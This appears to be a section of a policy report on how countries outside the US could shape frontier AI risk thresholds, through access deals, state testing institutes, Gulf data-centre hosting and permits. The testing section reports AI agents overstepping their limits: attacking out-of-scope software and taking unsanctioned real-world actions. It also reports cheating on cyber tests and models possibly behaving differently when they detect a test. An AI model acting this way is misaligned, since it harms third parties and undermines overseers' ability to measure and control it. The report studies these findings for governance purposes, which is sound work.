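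### Pressing for safety after securing access

A country that runs its hospitals and tax offices on an American model has more to lose from retaliation, so its threats are less credible. Forethought notes that a company also loses more by cutting off a country that uses its models heavily. But the US government may not care much about one company's losses, and Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the United States could cut others off at much lower cost to itself than they could impose in return. A state would probably do better to put its safety demands in the original contract than to raise them once it depends on the model.

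In an access deal, a host could ask for test results before each release, prompt reports of accidents, or early access for its own examiners in return for land and electricity. It could enforce these terms by threatening to cut off the power. A developer would probably accept them more readily than a demand to change its worldwide threshold, which might drive it to a less demanding host. Such terms are hypothetical for now. In June 2026, Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he thought no existing deal guaranteed even access to frontier models.

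Access deals could also make thresholds harder to tighten. Leicht wants developers to lobby Washington against restrictions on foreign customers. A government whose economy relies on each new model also has reason to oppose a safety rule that delays its release. A promise of equal access would still let a developer withhold a dangerous model from everyone.

Leicht thinks giving more countries a role would itself make AI safer. He told 80,000 Hours that if several governments could withdraw computing power or supplies, one volatile government would find it harder to make a disastrous decision. He admits he cannot trace every step from a data centre in Japan to a safer superintelligence. His argument also depends on those governments using their power to demand caution, but they might demand faster access instead.

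He opposes a general pause on AI development because the United States would lose its main advantage over China while Chinese chipmakers caught up. But he is sympathetic to banning closed loops in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems, since governments could not see what was happening inside them. Such a ban would in effect be a risk threshold set by governments.

Leicht also concedes that countries in the chip supply chain have "real leverage" over AI development. His example, in *The Awareness Gap*, is export controls on Dutch chip-making machines. He calls using this leverage "economically suicidal", but thinks a country might do so if AI had damaged its economy or security badly enough. He adds that many countries could slow AI's spread through regulation, which would reduce developers' revenue and discourage investment. He therefore disagrees with the coalition's supporters more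 about whether outside states would accept the damage to themselves than about whether they can hurt developers.

He leaves open the possibility that middle powers could influence AI development again if they first became stronger by pursuing their own interests, but they may not have time. Large data centres take up to two years to build, and he thinks a joint project would need about two years to deploy a frontier model if things went well. Forethought expects allies to lose leverage as the United States pulls ahead, so it wants them, while they are still building up their economies, to start pressing for limits on how superintelligence could be used against them. If a country waited until it was strong, developers might already have made the decisions it hoped to influence.

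## Influence through independent testing

Some outside states already test frontier models, without waiting for a stronger economy or a larger coalition. A third position holds that this testing is their most promising source of influence, because they can produce evidence that developers find hard to ignore and help decide how everyone else measures danger. They don't have to threaten anyone, so they are less likely to provoke the US government.

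Schwab and colleagues cite a version of this view from Hodes (2026), who expects voluntary commitments to develop into shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. They also cite Chatham House researchers who are less hopeful and expect that, as long as private companies hold the data on what models can do and institutions have no enforcement power, real coordination will come only after a cross-border AI crisis.

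Developers have encouraged independent testing. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier models for themselves, and Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what models can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

### How a test affects a threshold

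A developer acts on a risk threshold only once it believes a model has reached that threshold, and it bases this belief largely on tests. Test designers make many choices that raise or lower the score. Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it completes at least half of a set of simulated attacks. The model might complete 30% when testers stop each attempt after an hour and 60% when they allow a day. Only the longer test would trigger extra safeguards, even though the threshold is worded the same in both cases.

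Test conditions can change how capable a model appears. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in 2026 that letting AI agents use more computing power changed both their measured ability and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier. AISI also found cheating in all of its tests of cyber ability, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Tests can also understate ability, because a model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would in real use.

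An outside institute can influence a threshold in two ways. It can run a test that the developer did not run and show that a model exceeds the threshold. The developer has already publicly promised to act on such a finding, so in theory the institute needs no power of its own. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic treat test results as evidence for an internal decision and can give an outsider's result as little weight as they like. The institute can also persuade developers to measure more strictly, which would affect every later model.

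### The network of institutes

Britain and nine other members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the others as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United States. China is not a member. Kenya is the only African member, and the published accounts of the network's work describe no specific role for it beyond membership.

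In December 2025 the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In keeping with the new name, its members work on how to measure a model's abilities and leave open how much ability is too much. This probably makes it easier for the United States to remain a member, but it also leaves the network with no common threshold to put to developers.

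In July 2025 the members ran a joint exercise to improve methods for testing AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks by agents. Pairs of members have also tested particular models together. Britain and the United States examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 they found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

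The network finished its first best-practice guide in July 2026, when it met in Seoul. The guide tells independent testers how to define what they are testing, keep results comparable, record them properly, and draw out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation. Testers can easily miss a dangerous model if their elicitation is weak. Individual members have added their own advice. France's institute, for example, recommends that testers with little money first work out which decision their results would inform and which results would change it. This is sound advice, but testers can follow it only if someone with the power to make that decision is willing to consider their results.

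### Britain's tests of Mythos Preview and Astra

AISI has published the most detailed tests of any institute in an outside state. It measures cyber ability with 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, and with "ranges", which are simulated computer networks where a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later comparison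 in which Mythos Preview scored 68.6% on expert tasks and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. The two scores for Mythos Preview probably come from different tasks or settings, and they differ by more than the two models' scores do in the later comparison.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a second range, Cooling Tower, when AISI tested it in May. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with an American security company and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

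| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy, an AISI cyber range, imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI had left a route to the target in its earlier ranges but planted none in this one. The models had to obtain an administrator's credential for the research systems, and AISI gave them the goal but no hints. A typical run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's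 GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

The test conditions limit how much can be concluded from the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no human defenders. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* describes a setup error that let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant them to break into first. However, AISI thinks that both models can probably do more than it measured, and that a larger budget or human guidance could improve their results.

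AISI also tested whether Astra stays within its instructions. In a simulation with the cyber safeguards off, Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI warned that the models may have detected the simulation and changed their behavior.

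OpenAI reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model. In its own tests, Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's simulation drew on its staff's everyday work, while AISI gave the model a hacking goal and the opportunity to go too far. The difference is probably the best evidence that it matters who designs the test, since a safety committee that saw only OpenAI's figures would think the new model was an improvement, while one that saw only AISI's would be alarmed.

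### What the developers changed

OpenAI has made changes after British tests, mostly to its safeguards. In 2025 it gave AISI versions of its models with some protections removed, along with access to internal policies and to the models' written reasoning. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI responded by retraining models, changing its engineering and enforcing its policies differently, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. (CAISI is the American institute.)

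Safeguards have also improved more widely. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around an earlier model's safety rules but several hours for a later generation, according to the British technology ministry (DSIT) in its announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI could still get around the safety rules of every system it tested. Developers had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards, so AISI can claim only part of the credit for the improvement.

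Cases where testing changed a threshold are much harder to find. Anthropic was already treating Mythos Preview as too dangerous for general release when AISI published its results, so their publication did not cause that decision, though AISI may have shared some of them earlier. OpenAI promised in August to test Astra with government agencies and safety organisations, but it attributed the Critical rating to its own investigation. The Zero Energy results came out three months later and support the rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, but they did not lead to it.

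OpenAI responded to Zero Energy by saying that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and that the released version has stricter safeguards and requires a further security review for wider access. The clearest effects were in Britain. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı* reports that AISI gave its findings to the prime minister before he declared that it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

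An outside reviewer can sometimes affect how a developer assesses its own risks. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about the danger of a model automating AI research. In an updated review, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to make changes in the public version of the report. METR examined the reasoning behind Anthropic's judgement as well as the model, which brings a reviewer closer to the decision about a threshold than most government testers get.

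### Testing by permission

AISI's access depends on the developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the US and UK institutes as voluntary. *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that several developers pledged in 2023 to share their models with AISI, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had done so by June 2024, but that it was unclear whether OpenAI had provided any before release. A developer that dislikes an institute's findings can give it less time or fewer versions of the next model. An institute with damaging findings therefore has to choose between publishing them and keeping its access, and outsiders may never know that it faced this choice.

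Few governments have given their testers legal powers to use if developers don't cooperate. The EU has legal powers to evaluate models, but Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Like most government testers, AISI can warn the public and ministers, but it cannot delay a release.

Testing has also become riskier. Axios reported that in July 2026, agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during AISI's cyber tests. According to OpenAI, AISI had connected the agents to the internet without telling them explicitly how they could use it. AISI has since tightened its security, and it ran Zero Energy offline. OpenAI now gives outside testers recommended security controls for the most dangerous work. These precautions are sensible but may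 be too expensive for a small institute.

Money is short even in rich countries. On 3 December 2026, Canada announced $2 million for its AI Safety Institute to research cyber defence, days after disclosing an AI-enabled attack on government systems, according to Global News (2026). Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Even if the institute spent the full $2 million in one year, Anthropic alone would be spending about a hundred times as much per year. The $2 million pays for one line of research and is not the institute's whole budget, but it suggests modest ambitions.

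Building a test costs much more than running it. A dozen attempts at the Zero Energy range by GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the typical price, but an institute must also pay people to spend five months building the range, and pay for a replacement when a new model solves it on the first try. The institute also needs the developer to provide a version of the model with the safeguards off, which funding alone can't guarantee.

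### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside experts work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Six METR employees will also have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but can ask it to redact information in categories agreed in advance.

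Under OpenAI's November agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask for redactions, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

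Critics think this is less than Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on security or intellectual-property grounds and choose which employees Apollo speaks to. OpenAI has also acknowledged that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed. thezvi agrees that the terms fall short of the pledge, but he welcomes the assessments and thinks OpenAI picked good evaluators.

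Some of these evaluators come from outside states. Accenture has its headquarters in Dublin, and both Faculty and Apollo Research began in London. OpenAI's other three assessors, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, are Californian. But none of them represents a government, and the Irish and British governments have no say in what they examine. Accenture also has other business with Anthropic, which will pay for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have significant commercial ties of this kind.

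Outside states could probably make a useful contribution at modest cost by funding independent evaluators. Anthropic is discussing trials with nonprofits that would bring their own funding. If Canada or Japan funded such a team, its evaluators would depend less on the developer's money. The government could also ask them to examine issues important to its country, although Anthropic would still decide whether to give them access.

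### Who chooses what to test

Most of the people who design these tests work in rich countries. Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji criticise international AI governance for neglecting the priorities of the Global Majority, a term for the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions who make up most of the world's population. Schwab and colleagues report that Okolo and Raji see national and regional strategies as the most practical way to correct this. They also describe a similar imbalance in the Council of Europe's AI convention. Eleven non-member states helped negotiate it, including five from Latin America but none from Africa. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the relevant committee only in 2025, after the text was final.

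Applied to testing, the criticism is about more than fairness, because a threshold based on well-defended networks may be reached too late for countries that have few of them. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to hardened targets, and AISI built Zero Energy to represent one. Many hospitals and ministries in poorer countries have much weaker protection. In April, months before OpenAI rated any model Critical, Mythos Preview could already take over a weakly defended network in some attempts. A Kenyan or Nigerian institute could demonstrate this problem by testing models against networks like those its own government uses, which might lead a developer to apply strict safeguards earlier.

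Very few developing countries could run such a test today. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends that the network create joint funding, partly so that members without enough resources can take part in its working groups. This would help Kenya, but not the many countries outside the network.

A country without an agreement with any developer can still test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI found in 2026 that two of the leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. By testing these two, an institute in Nairobi or Lagos could learn roughly what those closed models could do to local systems. The results would come too late to affect the closed models' release, but the institute could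 use them to argue for a lower threshold for the next models.

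## Hosting compute in the Gulf

A testing institute depends on what developers agree to show it. A country that hosts a developer's data centres has stronger leverage because it can cut off their power. Leicht thinks this leverage could protect a host's access to frontier models, and it might also give the host a say over risk thresholds. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a good test case because it has cheap energy, a lot of money and a very large data-centre project with OpenAI.

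### The deal with Washington

The UAE and the United States announced a joint AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, during a visit by President Trump. The UAE was to get Nvidia's AI chips and other American technology. In return, it agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres built by Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *The Compute Hierarchy* (Ereli, 2026) likens the Gulf deals of that month to mid-twentieth-century arms diplomacy because they tied chips to security guarantees, investment and political alignment.

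*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), published in the Federal Register in July 2026, set out the detailed conditions. The rule keeps a licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to the UAE but exempts Emirati government agencies and eight American companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not among them. The rule also exempts two Emirati companies, the AI group G42 and its cloud division Core42. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI, still needs licences, but the US Commerce Department intends to treat its applications favourably.

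The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become US companies by then, they must apply to the department to keep it. American export-control experts had never seen such a clause, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026). Becoming a US company could mean incorporating in an American state, selling a majority stake to an American owner, or putting the most sensitive operations under a separate board. American ownership would be awkward for G42 because it offers governments computing power they can treat as their own, and US law lets investigators with a warrant obtain an American company's data wherever the company stores it.

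The US also restricts whom a Gulf data centre may serve. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires a licence for chips going to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to Chinese companies. A host cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between linked sites. If an American developer left, the UAE would therefore find it hard to replace it with Chinese customers.

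### How much computing power the Gulf hosts

The planned campus would cover 26 square kilometres and have 5 gigawatts of capacity. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that Reuters prices at $30 billion, up from an estimate of about $20 billion in spring 2025, according to *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says* (Cabral, 2026). G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company. When the partners announced Stargate UAE, they said G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it.

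The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. In August the Emirati builder, Khazna, said it had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) gives the first stage as 500 megawatts, but Khazna, Reuters and the UAE's ambassador in Washington all say 200. In late October, an opinion article in The National, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), still described the 200 megawatts as expected and called the project's progress unclear.

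Saudi Arabia has a smaller programme under Humain, which its sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. Humain and Nvidia plan up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, starting with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to UA.News' *从石油到人工智能*. In 2025 Washington approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each for Humain and G42. G42 has since gained its exemption, but Humain still holds an ordinary licence, which Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), attributes the gap partly to the UAE's closer defence ties with the United States. The US also keeps an export control officer in the UAE to help stop chips being smuggled elsewhere.

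OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company had about 1.9 gigawatts of total computing capacity in 2025, which is a rough point of comparison for the Gulf projects.

| Capacity | Gigawatts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first stage | 0.2 | due by the end of 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, complete | 1 | under construction |
| Whole UAE campus | 5 | planned, under revision |
| Humain's plan with Nvidia | up to 0.5 | planned over five years |
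| All data centres in the Middle East | about 1 | operating in 2026 |
| OpenAI, all sites | about 1.9 | 2025 |

The first stage of Stargate UAE equals about a tenth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in 2025, and OpenAI has kept expanding since. In October 2025 Altman said the company had committed to about 30 gigawatts in the coming years. If OpenAI builds all of that, the complete Stargate UAE will make up about 3% of it, even if OpenAI is the site's only customer. OpenAI would notice the loss of the site but could carry on without it.

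### Training and serving

A host's leverage also depends on what the developer uses the site for. In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips train one model for weeks or months and constantly exchange results, so they work best close together. If the host cut the power halfway through, the developer would have to find another cluster of similar size and continue from its last saved copy. That could delay the model by weeks or more, which might matter a great deal to a company in a close race.

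The work of serving users is much easier to move than training. Once a developer has trained a model, it can run copies in many data centres and send each request to whichever has room. Closing one data centre would cost the developer revenue and might make the service slower, particularly for customers nearby. It would not change how the developer trains its next model or at what point it considers a model dangerous.

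The boundary between training and serving models is becoming less clear. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt huge numbers of tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Generating these attempts is similar to serving a model to users, so a developer can spread the work over several sites. A Gulf data centre could contribute to training without being essential to it.

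Public descriptions of Stargate UAE focus mostly on serving models to users. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said it could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. The ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, said the campus could serve roughly half the world's population, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). The finished cluster would be large enough for a major training run, but OpenAI has not publicly promised to carry one out there.

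OpenAI's own thresholds could also keep its most dangerous models out of the Gulf. Its framework calls for strong protection against theft once a model is rated High, and anyone with physical control of a building could tamper with the machines inside. US law has become less of an obstacle, because the November rule removed an export control on the most advanced models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). But OpenAI could still decide that a foreign site was not secure enough. That gives it leverage over a host, which would have to meet its security standards to get such a model.

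### Who depends on whom

Chatham House suggests that energy may be the middle powers' strongest potential lever in AI, but it also describes the UAE as dependent on the United States, Nvidia and OpenAI. The UAE controls the land and electricity and has plenty of capital, but Washington controls the supply of chips and OpenAI chooses where to put its next data centre.

In many industries this balance shifts towards the host over time. Economists call this pattern the obsolescing bargain, and Raymond Vernon described it in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), using mines and oil fields. Before a foreign company invests, it can make possible hosts compete. Once it has dug a mine, it can't move it, so the host can demand higher taxes or a larger share. Leicht's argument about an expensive idle building rests on the same reasoning.

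The UAE does not fit this pattern well, because much of the sunk cost is probably its own. G42 is building the site, and Emirati utilities are adding power stations to supply it. The National lists a $980 million gas plant meant for data centres and a $6.1 billion solar and battery project that will provide a steady gigawatt from 2027. If the UAE switched off Stargate to press OpenAI over a risk threshold, its own companies would be left with an idle data centre.

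AI chips also go out of date much faster than a mine does. A data centre needs new ones every few years to stay useful for frontier work, and each purchase gives Washington another chance to set conditions. Four of the campus's five planned gigawatts have not been built, so OpenAI and its partners could respond to a threat by building the rest elsewhere. In the bargaining model, the developer's loss (*L*) is modest, while the host's own costs (*K*) and the retaliation it expects (*R*) are very large. A host's threat would be most likely to work shortly after a developer had paid for new equipment and started a training run on it, provided the host did not need replacement chips soon.

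The UAE has also said publicly that it does not intend to leave. In May 2026 its ambassador said, "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." This probably helped reassure Washington about China, but it also makes any threat to leave less credible.

The US government has far more power over American AI developers than any Gulf government does. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) gives the example of a dispute in March 2026, when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to restrict military uses of its model Claude. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction in one court, but another declined to suspend the designation. The company then reopened talks with the White House and, according to reports Gupta cites, will apply different guidelines to classified military work.

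### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The war between the United States, Israel and Iran began in February 2026, and in March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked the Bahrain site because it helped supply intelligence to the US military. Iran also named 18 technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, as legitimate targets.

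The damage lasted, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its UAE zones (a zone is a group of data centres that backs up the other zones). In April the Iranian armed forces had released a video threatening Stargate UAE, with a map purportedly showing its location. Two people told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already targeted.

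Reuters' sources say the UAE now expects to replace most of the single campus with a network of smaller sites around the country. It is considering underground halls, air defences, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power. G42 says work on the campus is going as planned, and the first phase is continuing. But the redesign will make hosting more expensive, and The National points out that splitting a cluster can reduce its training performance. The later phases may therefore be better suited to serving users than to training models, which would give the host less to bargain with.

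The strikes weaken a host's threat in another way, because a developer that keeps copies and spare capacity outside the Gulf in case of missile attacks is also prepared for a government that cuts off the power. The strikes also give the UAE more reason to value American military protection. But the war did earn the UAE some goodwill in Washington, since the July rule cites its "key role" in advancing US interests during the fighting.

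Developers and cloud companies have not given up on the region. Khazna said its customers were worried and wanted to know whether it was still building. EnterpriseAM cites estimates of 2.2 gigawatts under construction across the Middle East and another 12 gigawatts planned. Cheap power and quick construction evidently still matter a lot, though investors may reconsider after another attack. A former commander of the Revolutionary Guard warned in October that data centres could become targets again if the conflict resumed.

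### Gulf money in the developers

Gulf funds have also bought shares in the developers. Shares aren't exposed to Iranian drone strikes as a Gulf data center is, and they might give investors a direct say in a company's decisions. MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic's other known investors include Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and investment vehicles linked to the Abu Dhabi investors Mubadala and IHC.

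The size of these stakes and any special rights attached to them are unclear. Anthropic named no Gulf investor when it filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October, because none held the 5% that would have required disclosure. Ordinary voting shares let their owners vote for directors and on some major company decisions, but they don't let a small shareholder rewrite a safety framework.

Both companies also limit what shareholders can do through the board. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's directors. Under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation appoints the directors. An investor that wanted a stricter threshold would have to persuade the directors or those who appoint them, or make its next investment conditional on the change. Setting such a condition will be less effective if the companies can raise money from the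 public instead. Anthropic's existing investors expect a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion, so it should have plenty of other buyers for its shares.

EnterpriseAM suggests that Gulf stakes in American AI companies could still help the UAE in Washington. The investment supports those companies, which in turn support the US stock market, so the Trump administration has a reason to keep chips flowing. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake also own parts of G42 and would probably lobby for its chip supply. This gives the UAE leverage over US export policy rather than over developers' risk thresholds.

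### What the Gulf states have obtained

The UAE has gained a good deal. Besides the chip exemptions, the July rule makes it easier for the Emirati government to buy American military equipment. The first chips for the campus had arrived by May 2026. Saudi Arabia has gained its licence for Humain and the partnership with Nvidia.

OpenAI has also become more involved in the Emirati economy. On 2 November 2026, it announced a partnership with G42 and the state oil company ADNOC to use its models in planning oil production, transport and sales, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same day, it reached agreements with Mubadala on investment analysis and with the Abu Dhabi government on converting regulations into a form AI systems can process.

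None of the published terms concerns a risk threshold. The July rule governs who may receive chips but sets no conditions on how developers test models or when they must hold them back. Under the OpenAI partnership, ADNOC's experts will keep control of major decisions. This is a sensible safeguard, but it applies only to how one customer uses the models.

The agreements between the two governments may include private terms. Hdeel Abdelhady, a lawyer who specialises in export controls, told EnterpriseAM that outsiders don't know everything the agreements contain or how they are linked. But the UAE had little commercial reason to ask for stricter thresholds. It is spending heavily on a campus whose value depends on running the newest models, and stricter thresholds could delay those models.

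## Permits, grid connections and water

Most governments that host data centres have invested far less of their own money in them than the UAE has, but they can still refuse things a data centre needs before it can open, such as a building permit, a grid connection or the right to pump groundwater. Officials already use these powers on factories and housing estates, so a government needs no treaty or AI law to use them on data centres. In several countries, officials have made companies redesign data centres or pay for new power stations.

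### Who decides, and when

The details vary by country, but the usual division of powers looks like this.

| Power | Who usually decides | When it is strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Planning consent | local council or planning authority | before construction |
| Environmental review | environment ministry or agency, with appeals to the courts | before construction, or when a court reopens the review |
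| Water abstraction | water agency or local utility | while the company is choosing a cooling system |
| Grid connection | grid operator, under a regulator's rules | before the operator offers a connection, and again at switch-on |
| Tax treatment | finance ministry or investment agency | before the company commits to the site |

Officials have the most freedom to refuse a project early on. A refusal would hurt the company more once the data centre is built, but by then the company has permits that officials in most legal systems can revoke only if it breaches the conditions or a new law is passed. Grid connections are a partial exception, because a finished data centre earns nothing until it has power, and before turning the power on, the grid operator can check that the company has done what it promised.

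Tax breaks are different because the government gives up revenue it could keep, so it can ask for almost anything in return. Google's site in Uruguay, for example, is in a free trade zone, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google confirms construction of data center in Uruguay*.

### Ireland's grid connections

Data centres used 5% of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22% in 2024, according to the CRU, the country's energy regulator. In November 2021 the CRU told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The CRU considered a moratorium inappropriate, but William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* describes the effect as a de facto moratorium. The effect was strongest in Dublin, where most of the data centres are.

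The regulator published a replacement on 12 December 2025. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists its criteria for new data centres with connections above 10 MVA, or roughly 10 megawatts. A data centre must provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the maximum power it wants to draw from the grid, and that plant must take part in the wholesale electricity market. The company must also cover at least 80% of the data centre's annual demand with new renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland that have had no state support, and it has six years to get them running. Grid operators must also consider whether the grid at the proposed location has spare capacity.

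These conditions are expensive to meet. A data centre drawing a constant 100 megawatts would need renewable projects that average 80 megawatts over the year. If these were wind farms producing 30% of their capacity on average, it would need about 270 megawatts of turbines, in addition to the backup plant.

Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) notes that the policy covers only new applications. Companies with existing contracts are still expanding, and the grid operator EirGrid expects data centres to use 31% of Ireland's electricity by 2034 under those contracts alone.

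### Singapore's pause and its tenders

Singapore stopped most new data centres by withholding land. Over about five years the government had approved 14 on industrial state land, with 768 megawatts of capacity, compared with 307 megawatts in the five years before. In 2019 it told the industry that it was pausing the release of state land for data centres and their construction on existing state land, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). By 2021 the country had about 1,000 megawatts of data centre capacity in operation. In the ministry's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022), the minister said the government would still welcome data centres but be "more selective".

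Companies now compete for a fixed amount of data centre capacity in Singapore. A pilot round gave about 80 megawatts to Microsoft, Equinix, GDS and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance in July 2023. A second round, offering at least 200 megawatts, opened on 1 December 2025. The Economic Development Board's fact sheet *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) sets out the terms. Cooling and other overhead may use at most a quarter as much electricity as the computing equipment, which is a power usage effectiveness of 1.25. The pilot allowed 1.3, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Second Data Centre Call For Application*. At least half the power must come from sources such as biomethane or low-carbon hydrogen, and bidders also had to describe the investment, research and training they would bring.

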